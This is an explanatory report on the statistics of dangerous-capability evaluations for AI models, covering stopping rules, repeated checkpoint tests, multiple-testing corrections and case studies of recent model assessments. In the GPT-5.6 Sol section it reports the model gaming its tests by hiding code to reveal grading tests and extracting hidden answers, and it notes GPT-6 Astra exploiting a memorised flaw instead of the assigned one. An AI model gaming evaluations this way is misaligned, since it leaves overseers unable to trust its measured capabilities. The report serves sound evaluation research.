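Licensing exams show that a stopping rule can work when careers depend on the result. The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States and Canada, has adjusted its length to the candidate since 1994. The computer updates its estimate of the candidate's ability after each answer and ends the exam once that ability is above or below the passing standard with 95% confidence. In the format introduced in 2023, the exam has at least 85 questions and at most 150. If the result is still too close to call after 150 questions, the candidate passes or fails on the final estimate alone.

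Candidates know these rules in advance and can't choose a favourable moment to stop, whereas a developer who runs its own tests can unless the rule is fixed first. The exam also draws on a large bank of questions whose difficulty is known from earlier candidates, which AI evaluators usually lack. Its way of deciding close cases is less suitable for a danger threshold, because a candidate exactly at the standard who reaches the last question has roughly an even chance of passing.

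For an AI test, the regulator must fix the order of the items as well as the threshold and the accepted risk. If a developer put the hardest tasks first, even a capable model might fail the first 27 and be cleared. Khosravi and Huo require the evaluator to draw one random order before testing and to record the seed, the number a computer uses to generate that order, so that others can check it.

Testing the items in random order is enough for a claim about benchmark accuracy. For a claim about generalized accuracy, the evaluator also needs items drawn independently from the wider pool, and she should count each family of related prompts as one step. The model must stay the same throughout, because a model still in training has no single true rate to test.

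The regulator also has to set a maximum length and say what happens when the test reaches it without a verdict. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies the earlier idea of three verdicts to single questions, with a fixed budget of attempts. The system answers a question several times to test whether its error rate on that question is acceptably low, and gives the user an answer only if the test shows that it is. (The paper's interval formula is too narrow to hold at every sample size when the error rate is near 50%, so a regulator shouldn't copy it.)

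The way a regulator treats undecided results can greatly change the error rates. Suppose the regulator caps Wald's test of 5% against 15% at 93 attempts. If it passes undecided models, the risk of clearing a model at 15% rises from about 5% to 12%. If it requires safeguards for them, that risk stays below 5%, but the share of models at 5% that get unneeded safeguards rises from 3% to about 13%.

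## What goes wrong when every checkpoint is tested against the same threshold?

A developer that tests a model repeatedly during training has many chances to be wrong. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The effect depends on how the framework combines the results. If any crossing of the threshold triggers safeguards, more checks mean more false alarms but fewer missed dangers. If one favourable result is enough to clear a model, more checks mean more false clearances. If a model must pass every check, the risk of false clearance stays within the limit for a single check, and no correction is necessary.

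### Why developers test before training ends

A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. A developer who tests checkpoints can learn that a dangerous capability is approaching while there is still time to prepare safeguards or pause. Waiting until release to test would also leave earlier risks unassessed, because staff can misuse an unreleased model and outsiders can steal it.

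The lighter evaluations in the EU code are tests of this kind. In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, Measure 1.1 requires signatories to justify the trigger points they choose for these evaluations. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Measure 1.2 governs the lighter evaluations but doesn't specify how many checks to run or how to combine their results.

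The company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) similarly commit developers to testing whether their models are approaching dangerous thresholds. A developer that tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, as in Anthropic's earlier policy, runs only a few checks per model, while one that tests every week of a long training run may run 20.

### How false alarms add up

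Suppose a model's true rate stays just below a 50% danger threshold while the developer tests 20 checkpoints, each on 400 fresh items. The developer raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the rate is above the threshold, so each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms in all 20 tests is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%.

That figure is lower if the developer reuses the same 400 items. When those items happen to be easy for this model, every checkpoint scores too high, so the errors are correlated. Suppose the model's chance of success on each item stays the same from one checkpoint to the next, and it attempts each item once per check. The correlation between two checkpoints' scores, ρ, then equals the between-item share of the variance, which ranged from 30% to 77% across models on the GAIA benchmark. The chance of at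 least one false alarm in 20 checks is

1 − ∫ φ(u) × Φ( (1.645 − u√ρ) / √(1 − ρ) )²⁰ du

where u is the luck of the shared item set in standard units, φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x.

| Between-item share of the variance | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, or fresh items each time | 64% | 1.6 |
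| 30% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 77% | 21% | 4.9 |
| 100% | 5% | 20 |

In every row, training runs average one false alarm each. Reusing items doesn't change that average but concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs, so a second alarm on the same items is only weak confirmation of the first.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested 312 checkpoints from 24 fine-tuning runs on four models. It counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its measured rate of misaligned answers exceeded 6%, and tried several statistical predictors of this rate. One predictor raised seven false alarms, on 3.2% of the safe checkpoints. If false alarms were independent at that rate, a run of 13 safe checkpoints would have about a 35% chance of at least one. But five of the seven were on checkpoints of a single model, Mistral. A simpler predictor raised 53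 false alarms, 45 of them on Mistral, where it flagged every safe checkpoint. Correcting for the number of checks would not remove this systematic error.

### Which error grows depends on the rule

The next table compares three ways of clearing a model. Each check uses 400 fresh items and requires proof of safety, and the model's true rate stays the same throughout.

| Rule | Model at 50% wrongly cleared | Model at 45% wrongly restricted | Model at 40% wrongly restricted |
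|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 36% | 1% |
| Clear the model if it passes any of 20 checks | 64% | Practically never | Practically never |
| Clear the model only if it passes all 20 | Practically never | Almost always | 15% |

A rule that triggers safeguards after any failed check is the same as the rule in the last row. For a model whose capability rises during training, "practically never" is too optimistic, because the early checkpoints are well below the threshold and pass easily. But the released checkpoint still has to pass its own check. If its true rate is at or above the threshold, it passes at most 5% of the time, however many checks came before.

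The guarantee is stronger if training stops at the first failed check. The developer can then clear a later dangerous checkpoint only after clearing the first dangerous one, which has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance of clearing any dangerous checkpoint during the run is therefore at most 5%, without any correction for multiple tests. This limit no longer holds if the developer retests a failed checkpoint until it passes.

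The same reasoning applies to several capabilities. The EU code requires tiers for four risks. If a model must pass a separate test for each, a model that is dangerous in one of them still has to pass that test. But if the developer decides on safeguards for each risk separately, and the model is exactly at the threshold for all four, the chance that at least one dangerous capability goes without safeguards is 19%. This assumes that the tests are independent and that each has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous capability. A framework meant to limit the overall chance to 5% does need a correction.

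Reducing false alarms can be dangerous because it makes unsafe models easier to miss. A developer worried about false alarms could divide the 5% false-alarm rate by 20, which would require much stronger evidence of danger at each check. On 400 items, the chance of missing a model with a true rate of 55% would then rise from 36% to about 80% per check.

### Corrections and their cost

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted risk by the number of tests, so a 5% risk spread over 20 checks gives each check 0.25%. The correction is valid however the tests depend on each other, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes, so it also works when the developer reuses items. The *Šidák correction* allows only slightly more per check, 1 − 0.95^(1/20) or 0.256%, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cautions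 that it requires independent tests.

At the 0.25% level, a test needs about 1,330 items, rather than 617, to have an 80% chance of detecting a model 5 points above the threshold. Testing 20 checkpoints with fresh items each time takes about 26,600.

In the *Simes test*, the evaluator ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and raises an alarm if the smallest is at most 0.25%, or the second smallest is at most 0.5%, or the third is at most 0.75%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. Two checkpoints with p-values of 0.4% and 0.45% would trigger an alarm under Simes but not under Bonferroni. The test is valid for independent results and for the usual kinds of positive correlation, including the kind that reused items produce in the calculation above. An alarm shows only that at least one checkpoint exceeds the threshold, not which one.

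An evaluator who knows how strongly the errors are correlated can choose a less strict significance level. *StopLoss* (2026), which teaches AI agents to abandon tasks that are going badly, uses data to do this. It takes the highest warning score from each successful run and sets the stopping threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would have reached it. This limits the error rate for whole runs instead of single checks. Few developers have enough comparable training runs to copy this method, but they can simulate the runs. With 20 checks on the same items and a between-item share of 77%, each check can use a level of about 0.8%, which reduces the number of items needed from 1,330 to 1,050.

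All these methods require the evaluator to decide which tests belong together. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) corrected 24 p-values with Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni. Of the 15 results that were significant before correction, 7 remained significant when all 24 tests were treated as one family, and 11 did when each claim's tests formed a separate family. The paper declared the second grouping only after computing the first correction, so it rightly treats the stricter result as the main one. A developer who chooses the grouping after seeing the results could define a family as one checkpoint, one capability or one whole training run, whichever gave the preferred verdict.

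A looser approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to check whether training had changed models' abilities on individual questions, and found 32 changes in 4,848 before-and-after comparisons. Each checkpoint had only 32 attempts at a question, so a success rate of 50% would have had to rise to about 94% to count as a change. The approach is useful for finding items that deserve a closer look, but failing to detect a change is not enough reason to clear a model.

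It is unclear whether any developer corrects its dangerous-capability tests for the number of checkpoints. Outsiders could work out the error rate only if developers published, in a framework or model report, how many checks they run, whether the checks share test items, and how they combine the results.

### When the capability really is rising

The 64% figure assumes that the true rate stays next to the threshold for all 20 checks. That is the standard null hypothesis for repeated tests, but it describes training poorly. Suppose the true rate rises by 2 points per checkpoint, from 10% to 48%. Under proof of danger with 400 items, the chance of any false alarm during the run is less than 1%, because only the last few checkpoints are close enough to the threshold to trigger an alarm by chance. Correcting for 20 checks would make real danger harder to detect and prevent very few false alarms.

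Testing against the null hypothesis also makes no distinction between false alarms. An alarm at 48% is false, but if the next checkpoint will reach 50%, it only means the safeguards start a little early. For a rising capability, the more useful measures are how early a false alarm comes and how long a real crossing goes unnoticed.

A developer can use the rise by fitting a trend through neighbouring checkpoints. If 20 evenly spaced checkpoints are each tested on 100 fresh items, and the true rate follows a straight line, the standard error of the fitted value at the last checkpoint is about 2.2 points, compared with 5 from testing that checkpoint alone. Matching that precision without the trend would take about 540 items at the last checkpoint. If the developer reuses the same 100 items and half the variance is between items, the standard error falls only to about 3.9 points, because error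 from the choice of items affects the whole line.

Relying on the trend is risky when a capability appears suddenly. Suppose the true rate is 30% at 19 checkpoints and jumps to 55% at the last. The fitted line gives about 35% for the last checkpoint, well below the threshold, even though that checkpoint's own score would probably be above 50%. An evaluator who uses a trend should also test the latest checkpoint on its own.

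*Change detection* handles jumps better. A standard method, the cumulative sum, keeps Wald's running total but never lets it fall below zero, so early failures can't push the total low enough to hide a later change. With the earlier rates of 5% and 15% and an alarm at 6.9, a model that stays at 5% averages at least 1,000 attempts between false alarms, and a jump to 15% triggers an alarm after roughly 90 to 100 attempts on average. A lower alarm level would detect the jump sooner but give more false alarms. Because the method never clears a model and will eventually raise a false alarm if testing continues, it is best for deciding when to run a fuller test.

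### Screening cheaply and confirming on fresh items

A developer can also run a small test at every checkpoint and a large one only on checkpoints that the small test flags. Suppose the small test has 100 items and flags any checkpoint that scores 42 or more. It flags a model at the 50% threshold 96% of the time and a model at 30% less than 1% of the time. Each flagged checkpoint then gets a 617-item test that requires proof of safety. If three of 20 checkpoints are flagged, the developer runs about 3,850 items in total, compared with 12,340 if every checkpoint got the large test.

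The confirmatory test needs fresh items. A checkpoint gets flagged partly because luck raised its score, and counting those results again would bias the second test upward. Fresh items also show whether a high score came from training data that resembled the screening items.

If passing the screen is enough to clear a checkpoint, the risks of the two stages add up. A model at the threshold passes the screen 4.4% of the time. When it fails the screen, it passes the confirmatory test 5% of the time, so its total chance of being cleared is about 9%. To keep the total within 5%, the framework has to divide the risk between the two stages, for example 2.5% each. Under the EU code, a full assessment comes before release in any case, so if the lighter tests miss a crossing, the warning is delayed but the model is not cleared for release.

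### How late a crossing comes to light

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model that delay mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators can order their tests along it. They estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. In their model, tests can miss a danger but never give false positives. When new systems appear, earlier results still hold, and only tests for the newly reached levels of danger add information.

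The key quantity is the *test sensitivity* k, the rate at which tests detect danger per unit of the scale. If k is constant, the chance of having noticed that a system is past the threshold is

1 − exp( −k × (true danger − threshold) )

In the main illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. With the more sensitive tests (k = 2), evaluators notice the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive (k = 0.5), they take 1.5 steps and have just under a 10% chance of not noticing it before danger reaches 10.

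Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above a danger level of 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The weaker tests miss the crossing 40% of the time. Yet the average lag falls to 1.27 steps, because it counts only the crossings that the tests detect, and those are mostly the early ones. An average lag therefore means little without the share of crossings missed. If the threshold lies above 6, the tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

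The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real tests, but the model gives a good reason to prepare tests for levels above the threshold as well as near it. The model assumes there are no false alarms, which makes extra testing always look beneficial, so we cannot use it to decide how often to test or how strict each check should be.

### Why the best score of many is too high

After training, a developer may choose the checkpoint with the highest score on a test of useful ability. The highest score among 20 equally good checkpoints overstates their true rate by about 1.9 standard errors on average. If the true rate is 45% and each checkpoint is tested on its own 100 fresh items, the top score averages about 54%, which would appear to meet a 50% reliability threshold that none of the checkpoints meets. If the checkpoints are all tested on the same items, and differences between items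 account for half the variance in scores, the overstatement is about 1.3 standard errors.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The lowest score is too low by the same amount. If all 20 checkpoints had a true rate of 50%, the lowest score on 100 fresh items would average about 41%, so a developer could understate a danger by reporting only that checkpoint. Readers can't detect selective reporting from a single score and its confidence interval, so the report should include every check.

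Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks and recorded how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to get a correction for the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where two models shared the lead at 79.2%, the correction was 0.9 points, more than the median 2025 increase in the top score of 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

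Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The problem comes from chance rather than from developers seeing the questions, so keeping the benchmark private would not prevent it. The correction assumes a fixed set of models, so it doesn't cover a developer who uses each score to decide how to train the next version.

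Searching for a good prompt creates a similar problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 models on maths and law questions. Reporting the top prompt's score on the same items used to select it overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. They propose that evaluators freeze a shortlist of prompts after the search and test it on a separate set of items. The evaluator repeatedly splits these items in half, uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. This method stayed within 0.2 points of the reference value.

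That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the reference value is what the same weighting rule gives over a very large number of splits. The rule also weights prompts almost equally, giving one that scores 10 points higher only about 11% more weight. Part of the gap is therefore a real difference between the best prompt and an average one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between reporting rules can contribute. For a danger threshold, the best prompt matters most, because an attacker would use it. An evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of items and score that prompt alone on another.

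### Testing one version after another

A developer whose model fails may change it and test again, as the EU code expects. Retesting is reasonable, but each new version is another chance to pass by luck. If a test passes a model exactly at the threshold 5% of the time, and five successive versions are all at the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, address this problem for AI systems that analyse data and make yes-or-no decisions. The danger they guard against is a new version that makes false claims too often, such as declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not. Their procedure has three main features:

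- The evaluator freezes each proposed version and tests it on newly simulated data for which the correct answer is known.
- She approves it only if an upper confidence bound on its error rate is within the limit in every simulated scenario.
- She gives test number r a share of the total risk equal to 6 / (π² × r²). These shares add up to 1 even if the updates never end.

With a total risk of 5%, the first version would be allowed 3%, the second 0.76% and the twentieth 0.008%. A regulator who knows there will be only 20 versions can allow 0.25% for each, or divide the risk unevenly among planned tests, as clinical trials do. Under the open-ended division, the twentieth test would need about 2,140 items to give a model at 45% an 80% chance of passing below a 50% threshold, compared with 1,330 under the equal split.

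Fresh data matter as much as the stricter level. Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of a version that copies the correct decisions on every stored test case and makes false claims on everything else, yet would pass the old benchmark every time. A milder form of this can happen without any intent to cheat if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it refuses the same 300 harmful prompts.

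The procedure was tested on two AI analysts, one for drug-equivalence studies and the other for tests of new features in a shopping app. Another language model proposed ten updates in each run. Without validation, the analysts' error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, respectively, above the 5% limit. With validation, the rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, and the analysts kept 82% and 96% of the power that the best choice of acceptable updates would have given them.

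Simulated data with known answers cost very little in these examples, but new items for dangerous capabilities can be expensive. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of data that the evaluator simulates. A developer with a limited supply of items could reuse old ones for screening, where a false clearance only delays the warning, and save unseen ones for tests that could clear a model for release.

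## How have close cases been decided so far?

Developers have mostly decided close cases by treating a model as dangerous once they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. This standard does not specify how much doubt is acceptable. Outside testers have often had too little data for a clear verdict. In one case they had ten attempts at a single task, and in another their measurement ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how they counted cheating. Published results often give only counts, but readers can calculate uncertainty intervals from them, and several are wide enough to support more than one verdict.

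### Claude Opus 4: safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which make a model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. The threshold was qualitative. A model needed the protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could do this. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company as calling the safeguards "a precautionary and provisional action" and citing the model's growing knowledge of such weapons. Anthropic later wrote that better test results meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help.

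In effect, Anthropic required proof of safety. If it had required proof of danger instead, it would have released Opus 4 with the weaker safeguards of earlier models.

Part of the evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

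A trial with nine people in each group can detect only large effects. The true averages have to differ by about 1.4 times the standard deviation of individual scores for an 80% chance of a significant result. If that standard deviation is 20 points, the averages have to differ by 28 points. Suppose the plans averaged 30% without Claude and 60% with it. The ratio would be 2, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.3, so the result would be consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a tripling. A doubled score also wouldn't necessarily mean twice the danger, because a plan's score is not the same as its chance of working.

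Precaution imposed a relatively small burden in this case. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing the protections before any model needed them, because it expected one to reach the threshold soon. The measures against misuse were also narrow, covering only certain tasks related to these weapons. Under the cost rule described earlier, safeguards are justified at a lower probability of danger when a false alarm imposes only a small burden. A developer that has not yet built the safeguards faces a delay, and so has more reason to conclude that it can rule out the danger.

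### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra took 25 days and had two stages. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

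On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model at that level.

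The September statement attributes the change to more evidence and additional evaluations, but it doesn't date them individually. OpenAI probably finished building one of these tests after the first statement. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of them in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

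The suspicion about the first test was justified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different, published flaw from memory. A perfect score on 41 items has an exact 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100%, so it would have looked like very strong evidence.

The most direct evidence came from experts who watched Astra attack real software and were not allowed to give it ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

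These results prove that Astra can do such things, but not that it can do them to "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI describes only two targets. If OpenAI had tried only those two, chosen at random from all such systems, two successes would show with 95% confidence only that Astra's success rate is above 22%. But OpenAI mentions "several" evaluations of this kind without giving the number of targets or failures.

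Some of the other results include counts. The intervals below are calculated from those counts, assuming the challenges are independent. The last three rows are from Irregular, the outside testing company.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: flaws in software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 24% to 68% |
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 32% to 45% |
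| FrontierCyber, "Elite" challenges only | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0% to 41% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |

The first two rows leave little doubt that Astra is better at hacking than its predecessor, Sol. The last row alone would not show this, since two models that each had a 75% chance on every scenario would differ by three or more scenarios out of ten about 19% of the time. Astra's average success rate on those ten scenarios is stronger evidence, at 59%, or 32 points higher than Sol's. But Astra could be better than Sol without being Critical. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though seven failures on the Elite challenges are too few to rule out a success rate of one in three.

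A strict proof-of-danger rule could therefore have left Astra at the level below, High, because the word "many" remained unproven. On 7 August, OpenAI treated Astra as Critical as a precaution, without formally classifying it that way. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. These provisional restrictions served as a middle zone while testing continued. That seems a sensible way to handle a close case, since a false alarm would have delayed work by a few weeks, while a false clearance could have left a dangerous model poorly guarded. The approach would be easier to judge if OpenAI had said on 7 August which results would lead it to lift the restrictions.

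### How refusals can change a verdict

The same system card has a closer case in biology, where OpenAI treats Astra as High, meaning that it may give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI compares Astra's scores on four tests with "indicative thresholds", most of which are based on how well experts do. These thresholds work much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, in that a score above one prompts caution but doesn't by itself show that the model has the capability the framework describes.

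One of the four has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%, which is what the experts' most common answers scored. Astra refused many of the questions. It scored 63.33% (38 of 60) with refusals counted as wrong and 90% (54 of 60) with refusals counted as right. OpenAI uses the 90% figure as a cautious upper limit. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores, and the table adds the score that method would give here.

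| Refused questions | Score | Exact 95% interval | Compared with 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 38 of 60 (63%) | 50% to 75% | Clearly below |
| Left out | 38 of 44 (86%) | 73% to 95% | Undecided |
| Counted as right | 54 of 60 (90%) | 79.5% to 96.2% | Probably above |

Even the last row is close. The two-sided interval just includes 80%, but the result passes a one-sided test at the 5% level, because a model at exactly 80% would get 54 or more right only 3% of the time. How OpenAI treats 16 refusals matters much more than sampling error. Counting them as right is appropriate for a danger threshold, because someone may find a way around the refusals. But then training a model to refuse more can raise its measured danger.

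Astra is above three of the four thresholds if refusals are counted as right, and two if they are counted as wrong. OpenAI concludes that it should treat the model as High "precautionarily", but doesn't say how many thresholds a model must exceed to be classified that way. It also thinks two of the tests may no longer distinguish between models and is considering dropping them.

The thresholds are estimates too. Astra fell short on only one test, a set of 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. It scored 45% with refusals counted as right, and the threshold is 54%, the 80th-percentile score in a group of 19 scientists. Astra's 95% interval is about 36% to 55%, which just includes the threshold. But 19 people are too few to estimate the 80th percentile of all such experts precisely, and the 95% interval for that percentile runs from the eighth-highest score in the group to the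 highest. Another threshold comes from 12 experts, and there is a 7% chance that all 12 would score below the true 80th percentile.

The gap between an alert threshold and the dangerous rate is a guard band, and its width has to suit the number of questions on the test. If the dangerous rate is 80% and the test has 60 questions, a model at exactly that rate would fail to trigger an alert set at 75% about 13% of the time, and an alert set at 70% about 2% of the time.

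OpenAI was less cautious about the levels it decided Astra had not reached. For the Critical level in biology, it used four new or retained tests and concluded that Astra was not Critical because it crossed none of the thresholds, which is in effect the score-alone rule. In one test, the model ranks 1,100 virus variants by how well they assemble. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. With that many variants, the interval is only about 0.48 to 0.57, so requiring proof of safety would have given the same verdict. The threshold is less certain, and OpenAI calls it preliminary.

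The result is less conclusive for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI decided that Astra was below High. One of the tests contains 41 real bugs from the company's research, and Astra fixed the equivalent of 32 of them (78%), which OpenAI reports is below its indicative threshold. The exact 95% confidence interval is 62% to 89%, so the test shows that Astra is below the threshold only if the threshold is above 89%. If the threshold is 85%, for example, a company that treated "cannot rule out" as High, as OpenAI did in biology, would need evidence from the other tests to classify Astra as below High.

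### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

To measure how long a task an AI agent can handle, METR gives it software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a framework's threshold were anywhere in that interval, the result would be undecided.

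The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was harder to measure because it cheated. METR (2026) found more cheating by it than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but this time it also published results under other ways of counting them. The last column compares each result with a hypothetical threshold of 100 hours.

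| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Compared with 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Undecided |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above, on the estimate alone |

Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model does the work as intended, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as success measures whether the model can get the result by any means. That may be the right measure for some kinds of hacking, but not for research, where a faked result is useless. Leaving the attempts out avoids the choice, but it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

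METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Its argument has three steps:

1. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, did not show a large jump.
2. The long-term trend in AI capabilities made a large jump unlikely.
3. Sol was therefore not far beyond the best existing models, and so not capable of fully automated research.

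The last step depends on an assumption that METR leaves unstated, that existing models were well short of the threshold.

This is effectively Bayesian reasoning. The new measurement was too uncertain to change METR's earlier beliefs, so they largely decided the result. The method is reasonable when a threshold is far away, because the evaluator then doesn't need a precise measurement. But it would give the same reassurance about a model that had jumped ahead of the trend if the tests were too noisy to show the jump. The argument also relies on the developer's own scores. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. METR also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

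METR's conclusion covers only the Critical level. OpenAI itself decided that Sol was also below High, the next level down, and reported this in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A rule requiring proof of safety would have needed another measurement to support that decision, because none of the three horizons is reliable enough to prove that Sol was below High.

### Claude Opus 5: a verdict by comparison

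Anthropic also relied on comparisons when it assessed Claude Opus 5 in 2026, judging the model's research abilities comparable to those of its earlier Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. On chemical and biological weapons, it treated Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not with new ones.

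A comparison of this kind can save a lot of testing, but it carries over any error in the earlier verdict. If evaluators wrongly cleared Mythos 5, finding that Opus 5 is comparable would not be reassuring. Evaluators also need to state how large a difference still counts as "comparable". Otherwise, small increases in risk could add up from model to model, as they could under the EU's "similarly safe" test.

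Under proof of safety, Anthropic would need an upper limit on how much the model speeds up research, which is difficult to measure. Without one, a finding of "not close" can still be convincing if the gap is obvious to the people who do the work. As the gap narrows, their impressions become a weaker basis for a decision. The blogger thezvi made a related complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026). He agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 under the existing safeguards but thought the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. He made this prediction before anyone had tested Opus 5, so it does not show that the later decision was wrong.

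### A simulated network attack: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes test results but does not clear models for release. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on attacks of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model later completed it in 6 of 10.

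These results are too uncertain to show that the newer checkpoint is twice as good. The exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would occur about 26% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

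The decision depends on how the threshold is worded. If a framework required safeguards for any model that can complete such an attack, both checkpoints would need them, because one genuine success is enough. If the threshold were success in half of all attempts, a decision based on the score alone would clear the older checkpoint and restrict the newer one. The results don't prove that either checkpoint is above or below that threshold, so a rule that required proof of safety would clear neither, and a rule that required proof of danger would restrict neither.

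The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress than the change from three to six, but it doesn't prove a sudden jump, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. AISI concludes only that its estimates can change meaningfully with a later version of the same model, so developers can't assume that one set of results covers every checkpoint.

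More attempts at The Last Ones would make the model's success rate there more precise, but they would not show how it does on other networks. For that purpose, ten attempts at one simulation count as one item. The simulated networks are also small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so the results are little evidence of how it would do against hardened targets, the focus of OpenAI's Critical level.

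### How the disclosures compare with STREAM

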